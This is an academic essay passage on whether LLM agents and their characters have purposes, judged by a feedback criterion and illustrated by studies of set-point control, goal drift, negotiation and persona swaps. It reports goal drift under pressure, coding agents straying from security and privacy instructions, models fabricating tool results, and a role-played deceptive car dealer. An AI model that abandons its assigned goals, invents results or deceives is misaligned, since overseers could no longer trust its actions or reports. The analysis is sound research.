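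Requiring an agent to control the state itself, and not a reading of it, would be too strict, because people also know the state of the world only through their senses. A careful engineer differs from a cheat in using several readings that are hard to fake at once, such as the tests, the code and a sample bill worked out by hand, and in treating a disagreement between them as an error.

### Holding a level near a set point

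The number of failing tests can't go below zero, so an agent that always tries to reduce it can't overshoot. But a temperature can be above or below a set point such as 20°C. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a task whose target could also be missed in either direction. At each of 100 steps, the model read the current level of a quantity and chose how much to add, but it could not subtract. The level then changed by a random whole number between −5 and 3, and the model lost points if the level was more than 10 units from its target.

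Both models largely succeeded. Staying close to the target for a hundred steps takes correction based on the readings, so this is a fairly good example of a language model acting as a thermostat. A model that added 1 at every step without reading anything would cancel the average random change of −1, but the variation would still accumulate, and by step 100 the level would have a standard deviation of about 26 units around the target.

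Some runs went badly wrong when the model had to hold two independent levels. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased the amount it added to the second level by five at almost every step, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. By then the level was 10,984 units above its target, even though the growing error had been in the model's input throughout.

Throughout the printed parts of that run, the model kept the first level within about 10 units of its target. When the level fell 6 short at step 99, the model added exactly 6 at the next step. It did not keep another variable under control, though both were reported in the same message.

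The steps in the runaway grew by a constant five, as if the model were continuing a number series in its own earlier answers. This doesn't look like positive feedback from the error, which would make the steps grow in proportion to the error. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list imitation of earlier answers among several possible explanations. An observer could test for imitation by reporting the second level as back on target. If the model still adds 330, then 335, it is following the series rather than the reported level.

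Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran only ten trials per model, published runs chosen to illustrate failures, and gave no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents fail this way.

### Goals under pressure

An agent may read its tool results correctly but start correcting toward a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this drift in models that managed a simulated investment fund. In one example, the system prompt told the model to maximise profit, while emails and news items pressured it to care about carbon emissions. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suit the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

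All four models drifted to some extent, and a more forceful system prompt reduced the drift considerably. In some runs, the models had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to their main one. They were worse at selling the stocks they had bought for the temporary goal than at buying the right ones afterwards. Drift was mostly low when filler of the same length replaced the earlier part of the conversation, but it rose when meaningless sentences replaced only the model's own replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies rather than losing track of a distant instruction, though few of the correlations were significant.

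Newer models drift much less. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift*, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models may be correcting their lapses, or the emails may never have influenced them.

A second experiment comes closer to separating these explanations. Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over a portfolio and a conversation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, so each started with a large error. Several models that had been steady before continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the settings tested. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to order a queue of patients, most recovered well from the same kind of handover.

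After working toward a temporary goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones, although the system prompt told them to use the whole portfolio. Menon and colleagues' drift score can still fall in this case, so an observer who saw only the score might conclude that the agent was steering back to its goal. Suppose a fund starts with 100 units of the wrong stocks, buys 10 units of the right ones each quarter and sells nothing. The score is then the share of wrong stocks in the portfolio, which falls from 1 to 0.5 in ten quarters although the fund still holds all the wrong stocks.

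Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, which is like turning the dial on a thermostat. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently went on as before. If these models were correcting toward any state, it was closer to the one implied by their earlier actions than to the one in the new instruction. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched.

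Drift can also depend on the direction of the pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents strayed more readily from instructions that went against security or privacy than from instructions that protected them. A system whose only goal came from its prompt should not show this asymmetry unless the pressure was stronger in one direction. The result is consistent with the agents having a second set point from training.

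### Measures of goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choice gives 15 cm on average, the model reaches 16.5 cm, and its measuring skill would have allowed 17 cm, the score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures poorly still scores 1 if its tower is as tall as its skill allows.

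In this task, models could measure each block as often as they liked, with a random error of about 10% each time. Averaging four measurements halves the error. But every model took fewer measurements when it had to build something with the blocks than when it only had to find a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more.

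The score and the feedback criterion measure different things. In another task, the model receives all the block heights at the start and only has to state how to divide the blocks between two towers, so it can score 1 without receiving any feedback. A thermostat would presumably score 1 at heating a room, since it has no unused capability.

Everitt and colleagues' falling-tower test comes closer to a test of feedback. The model builds a 15-block tower, which collapses at a preset height, and can then rebuild or give up. Most models' willingness to rebuild matched their scores on the main tasks. But persistence is hard to tell from repetition, and the researchers note that weaker models sometimes got stuck producing the same output. Telling the model after the collapse that nobody needs the tower any more would help distinguish them, because an agent that rebuilds it anyway is probably only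 repeating itself. *InferenceBench* describes the opposite failure, in which an agent stopped trying new settings after one failed restart, although it still had a working server, a valid measurement and plenty of time.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B moved through a maze one step at a time. It chose the best step less often when the goal was far away, but turning or mirroring the maze made no difference. When the maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps led toward the key. Like Scheffler's cat with the cream, the model sometimes went after something that was not its goal.

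Arghal and colleagues could also recover the rough positions of the model and the goal from the model's internal activations, and the model's steps were broadly consistent with those positions. This somewhat supports the view that a goal-directed system represents its goal. If changing the goal position inside the model also changed its next step to match, that would be better evidence that the model uses that position to choose its steps.

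### Whether the loop has to leave the text

Some people who study agency hold that an agent needs a closed loop through the world, and Ferreira's definition also requires feedback. On the first view, a chatbot with no tools and nobody to talk to can at most present an agent. Others would answer that text is enough, because a model can read and correct what it has written.

The case for crediting the world with the correction is that a tool result can supply information the model lacks. Models have a poor record of catching their own errors, so a model with the wrong rule for part months will probably confirm that rule when it rereads Marlow's reasoning. A failing test can contradict the rule because neither the model nor Marlow determines the result.

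But tool results reach the model as text, and the model may not distinguish a real result from an invented one. When Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length, the models often made up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. A model that writes "block a measures 9.6 cm" without waiting for the measurement can go on to build a tower using that figure, and its transcript will look like that of an agent learning from the world. The difference shows only if someone changes the block and checks whether the reported measurement changes too.

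Whether Marlow needs feedback from outside the text depends on where the controlled variable is. If the goal is a reply of 40 words or a poem of 14 lines, the error is entirely in the text, so a loop through the text is complete. A word-counting tool would only measure the error more accurately. Whether the rent calculator works, or whether a lease is in the folder, is a fact outside the text, and Marlow can correct toward such a goal only if it gets feedback from outside. Someone who says that agency requires a loop through the world also has to say that goals about text don't count, and it isn't obvious why a poet's goals shouldn't.

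Over half of the commercial agents' repairs in Lin and colleagues' study took one edit. Taken strictly, the feedback criterion awkwardly treats such a repair like the snake's strike, while a weak agent that blunders through six test runs counts as purposive. A defender can say that the skilled agent would have responded to a failing test if there had been one, but this works only when the agent can run tests. If the association takes the test tool away, the model may write exactly the same edit, but by the criterion it is no longer correcting toward passing tests, just as a heater on a timer does not correct toward a set temperature, however well it warms the room.

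Even a complete feedback loop explains only part of what Marlow does. Ferreira observes that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour toward an active target, but not how that target became the active one. The test reports can account for the fall from 12 failures to 0, but not for why Marlow was repairing the rent calculator instead of looking for the lease.

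## Whose goal a loop serves: the character, the model or the program

Suppose an observer establishes that test reports steer Marlow's repair of the rent calculator. The feedback loop passes through the user's request, Marlow's description, the network's weights, the software that runs the tests and a code file. By the feedback criterion, something here has a purpose, but the criterion doesn't identify what.

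### Where the object ends

The 1943 paper starts from an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings for study". Nothing counts as input or output until an observer has separated the object from those surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that each division in their classification arbitrarily singles out one interesting feature. They give no rule for choosing the object, perhaps because a torpedo has an obvious physical boundary.

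Even with a thermostat, we can draw the boundary of the object in several places. If the object is the metal strip and its switch, the loop closes outside it, through the heater and the room. If the object is the whole house, the loop is inside it and an open window is an input. If the object also includes the person who sets the dial, 20°C becomes a means to her comfort, and she will change it when she has a fever. None of these boundaries is wrong, but each gives a different answer about whose goal it is and what that goal is.

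An experiment can't choose the boundary. It can show which part of the loop holds the goal state and which part does the correcting.

### Swapping one part at a time

Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature at which the room settles, so the dial holds the goal state. Replacing the metal strip with one that doesn't bend stops the heater from responding to temperature, so the strip does some of the correcting. An observer can test a character's loop in the same way, by changing the character, the model or the program while keeping the other two fixed.

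| Keep | Change | If the correction heads for a new state | If the correction stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and program | The character's description | The description carries the goal state | The description also contributes to the correcting, for instance by asking for checks |
| Description and program | The model | The model carries the goal state | The model does the correcting |
| Description and model | The program | The program carries the goal state | The program does the correcting, or supplies the signal for it |

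The replacement has to do everything the old part did except respond to the error. Unplugging a thermostat stops it from correcting the temperature, but that doesn't mean the power station compares temperatures. Likewise, replacing a model with one that can't write a sentence would show very little. A better replacement would write equally well and use the same tools, but ignore the error.

A swap that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because two parts may have the same goal. If Marlow's prompt includes an instruction to be honest and the developer also trained the model to be honest, deleting the instruction may have no visible effect, so the observer has to change both the prompt and the model.

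A swap can also leave the goal state the same and change only how strongly the system corrects toward it, which is k in the error equation.

### One model and two prices

Negotiation is a clear case because one model can play both sides. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a bargaining game in which the seller must maximise an item's price and the buyer must minimise it, each with a private target and limit. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) uses similar prompts for a house sale. One buyer prompt sets a target of $225,000 and a ceiling of $235,000, and one seller prompt sets a preferred price of $240,000 and a floor of $225,000.

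Suppose the same model plays both the buyer and the seller, and the program gives it the buyer's prompt on the buyer's turns and the seller's prompt on the seller's. If the price under discussion is $232,000, the model proposes less with the buyer's prompt and more with the seller's, although the weights and the conversation so far are the same. Changing the character's description changes the direction of the correction, so the goal states are in the descriptions. The model compares the current price with the goal state for both characters.

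Suppose each speaker, when restating the price, moves it a fifth of the way to their own target. Starting from $232,000, the buyer moves it to $230,600, the seller to $232,480 and then the buyer to $230,984. Eventually the price alternates between about $231,667 after the buyer's turn and $233,333 after the seller's.

If an observer takes the whole dialogue as the object and edits the price to $238,000, the price returns to the same two values, so the dialogue seems to control it around $232,500. No prompt contains that figure, and neither character is trying to reach it. She can find the two goals behind it by changing one part at a time. If she lowers the buyer's target to $215,000, the midpoint of the two values drops by half as much, to $227,500. If the program skips the buyer's turns, the price climbs toward $240,000.

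Actual bargainers make separate offers and concede. A seller who goes from $250,000 to $247,000 to $244,000 no matter how the buyer replies is following a schedule, like a heater on a timer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the best sellers opened far above cost and conceded in measured steps, so buyers who resisted differently paid different prices. Weaker buyers conceded quickly and uniformly. Only the sellers' pattern suggests that they relied much on the other side's replies.

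If a user instead asks one model to write the entire haggling scene as a story, both private limits are in the same context, and the buyer may happen to offer exactly the seller's floor. The scene may end in a sale because such scenes usually do. The observer can test this by asking for a story with the same characters and targets in which the sale falls through. If the offers now drift apart, the user's request was steering the price at least as much as the characters' targets were.

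### What the model adds to the bargain

The model can tilt the result even when prompts fix the targets. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained a model in both roles against itself and found that prices moved toward the seller's side instead of the midpoint, and that fewer negotiations ended in a deal. A model that is better at selling than at buying would produce the same tilt as one that wants high prices. If the seller in the example above removed a quarter of its error each time and the buyer still removed a fifth, the price would alternate between $232,500 and $234,375. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could ask the model to play a buyer who wants to pay as much as possible, perhaps to help a friend, and a seller who wants to charge as little as possible. If the price still ends up high, the model may have a preference about prices. If the price ends up low, the seller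 has prevailed again, and the tilt follows the role.

Changing the model while keeping the role also seems to mainly affect the strength of the correction. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), several models played a buyer with the same goal. A fairly small Qwen model trained for the task scored 0.77 on a measure combining savings with completed deals, against 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3.1. In the deals they closed, the Qwen model captured about 84% of the available gain and GPT-5.4 about 44%.

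The description can also affect strength. The same paper includes an "unyielding" seller, whose prompt tells the model to be overly stubborn. But a model may ignore part of its description. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that GPT-4.1-nano opened near the seller's maximum whether the prompt made the seller's position strong or weak.

### Removing the persona from a story

The closest thing to a full swap test uses fiction. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through, rebuilt their characters as personas, and had six models continue the stories by playing those characters. At 3,846 decision points, they also had the model choose again with the acting character's persona removed, leaving only the name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line by means such as force or deception.

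About three quarters of the time, the model's choice without the persona already fell within the range the persona would support. The persona kept the character within that range and changed the step on the scale at only 7% to 18% of decision points, depending on the model. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did so 80% of the time, compared with 66% without the persona. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "the model sets how far the character will go".

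The replays also stalled. The author resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 originals, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses. By the feedback criterion, a character who stays far from her goal and does nothing to get closer is hardly correcting her behavior, however faithfully she describes the goal. The character Isolde scored 100 for traits in every interview and affirmed each time that her supremacy came before any moral restraint. But when a decision called for force, she backed down, as did the model without her persona.

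The study leaves two of the three swaps incomplete. It removed a goal, which is a weaker test than reversing one. Another character, Sela, wants to restore her town's water supply, and an experimenter could give her the aim of cutting it off and see whether her actions reverse. The study also used the same program with all six models. A component running on GPT-5.6 Sol chose who acted next and decided the consequences of every action. If that component dampened conflict, the stories would have stalled in the same way whichever model played the characters. The comparison of single decisions with and without the persona is safer, because the surroundings were the same in both cases.

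### A simulator with no goals

The house sale fits the simulator view that the model has no stake in the goals of the characters it produces. In *Simulators*, the essay that set out this view, janus notes that one scene can contain several agents.

The model may still have goals of its own. An actor can play a miser one night and a spendthrift the next while always trying to finish in time for the last train. To find such a goal in a model, an observer has to look for a variable that the model corrects in the same direction whichever character is speaking. The caution in *ANIMASK* is a candidate, but it may be a fixed tendency to choose milder actions. An experimenter could test this by editing several stories to make them more violent. If saints and gangsters both steer back toward calm, and do so more strongly the more violent the story has become, the model is correcting toward calm.

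"Simulators" quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that GPT-3 doesn't seem to have goals beyond completing text. By the feedback criterion, a model in use doesn't even have the goal of predicting text well, because it gets no feedback on how good its last prediction was. The loop that corrected its predictions ran only during training.

### Characters as roles

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a part, and say that it is "role-play all the way down". They define the simulator as the model together with token sampling and a user interface, and hold that this simulator has no goals of its own, not even simulated ones. A character can appear to have goals to the extent that the role-play is convincing.

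Shanahan and colleagues' best example is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks questions to guess it. If the person gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because no object was fixed at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think a character is likewise a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation continues.

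This applies to unwritten goals, such as Inspector Hale's pursuit of a culprit whom the model hasn't chosen yet. But the house buyer's target of $225,000 is written in the context. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could likewise record its object in a hidden monologue. An observer can use their method to check whether the buyer has a settled goal, by regenerating its next offer 20 times. If the offers scatter as though the buyer might want almost any price, there is no settled goal. If they cluster and the cluster moves when the written target changes, the sentence in the prompt sets the goal, as a dial would.

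A feedback loop can be running while a model uses a character's description, even though the description alone can't correct anything, just as a thermostat dial can't heat a room by itself. The objection that a character is only a string of text is therefore a reason not to credit the description with the whole loop, but it doesn't show that there is no loop.

Another example from Shanahan and colleagues comes close to feedback. A dishonest car dealer, played by a model, deals with one buyer who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in the role, the model has to deceive each buyer about what that buyer doesn't know. If the first buyer then looks up the car's age and the dealer switches to some other deception, the reply corrects for a disturbance to the buyer's belief. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the chatbot literally intends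 to deceive, but the feedback criterion requires no intention, so the role-played dealer can be purposive even if they are right. They concede that when role-play affects the world, the distinction between merely playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look moot. They also warn that the distinction between simulator and character may break down in models that developers have trained further.

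### Goals written in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give the written goal a larger role. They discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program records each character's observations in a "memory stream" and has a language model write plans from them. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into the plan.

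On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a sentence beginning "You desire that" in the memory stream is the best candidate for a desire of this kind, because the program gives it the right effects on planning and action. They compare the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex.

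The swap test supports this location for the goal state. An experimenter could replace the party with a petition as the goal and see whether the conversations change. If the experimenter removed the step in which the program passes goals to the planner, the description and the model would be unchanged, but presumably nobody would organise a party. So the purpose belongs to an assembly that includes the program, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a language agent.

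A desire in their sense still isn't a purpose under the feedback criterion, because an agent could act once on a written goal and, like the snake, never check the result. The Smallville character did use the residents' answers, but a stricter test would be to lock the café on the day of the party. If the character finds another room, it is correcting its actions to make the party happen.

### Goals as the best explanation

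Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as the rational behaviour of something that has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, appeal to this view when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions or only transmit other people's content, as photocopiers do. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

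In the house sale, interpretation readily attributes the goals to the characters, because that description explains the behaviour. Saying that the buyer wants $225,000 and the seller wants $240,000 predicts every turn, whereas saying that the model wants both prices predicts nothing about its next offer.

An interpreter can attribute beliefs and goals to a detective in a printed story just as well as to a language model's character. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, gives two conditions for agency and treats them as essentially equivalent. The first is that describing the system in terms of beliefs and goals is useful, and the second is that the system adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals. The detective meets only the first. The feedback criterion requires only a weaker form of the second, since it doesn't require coherence across many environments. Ward finds the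 evidence for agency in current models inconclusive, partly because they may adapt to arbitrary features of a prompt.

The two approaches can also conflict over Isolde. An interpreter who relies on her interviews will say that she wants supremacy, but an observer who disturbs her position and finds that she makes the same choices as a model without her persona will say that this goal isn't steering her.

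### Conversations as owners

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether these states are the same as human ones. He identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than with the model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still one real cart that the customer can fill and empty.

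Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers the search for a physical location reasonable but a dead end, and thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. The feedback criterion doesn't settle that question, but it supports much of Chalmers's answer about location. Moving Marlow's conversation to another data centre doesn't stop or redirect its corrections, so the goal doesn't belong to any particular machine. The record of the conversation matters more, because errors are fed back through it. But the record isn't the only influence, since one model that inherited a drifting fund and its record recovered, while several others went on drifting.

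A thread is also sometimes too large. If one model writes the whole haggling scene, the buyer and the seller share a thread but correct the price in opposite directions. A thread can be too small when a program keeps goals outside the conversation, as the one running the companion Day did.

### Whether simulated control is control

Even if the swap test gives a clear answer, one could object that the buyer isn't actually buying a house. Perhaps its control of the price is only simulated, and simulated control isn't real control, just as a simulated storm isn't wet.

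Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, accepts the point about storms but denies that it applies to every activity. A computer that multiplies really calculates, and a chess program really makes moves. He argues that conversation is similar, because each message changes what comes next, whereas a philosophy book stays the same when its reader objects. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats learning from a chatbot as learning from fiction. Both can be right, since improvised theatre is fiction and still changes in response to its audience.

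Whether simulated control is real control depends on the controlled variable. Consider four thermostats set to 20°C. The first hangs on a wall and controls the temperature of a room. The second exists only in a computer simulation of a house. It heats no real room, but the program does hold a number near 20 when an experimenter disturbs it. The third is in a printed novel, where the heating comes on when the heroine opens a window. Nothing in the novel holds the temperature steady, because the opened window can't change the sentences that follow it. The fourth is in a story that a model is still writing. If an experimenter inserts an open window and the heating comes on, and does so again after a broken skylight and a snowstorm, the text shows something like control of a described temperature. If the model instead has the pipes freeze because a crisis suits the plot, the story describes a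 thermostat but doesn't show that kind of control.

The house price behaves like the last two thermostats or like the simulated one, depending on how firmly the buyer's offers oppose a disturbance. Denis notes that a model's promise needn't be a personal commitment, so the buyer may not be answerable for what it offers. That matters for contracts but not for the feedback criterion, which a thermostat meets without being answerable for the temperature.

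In the prompts from *LLM Rationalis?*, each reply also includes the current offer and a true-or-false entry for whether the speaker believes they have an acceptable deal. A programmer could connect that entry to a bank account, so that the program transfers the money when both sides enter "true". The buyer's loop would then control what somebody actually pays, even though the prompt and the model had not changed.
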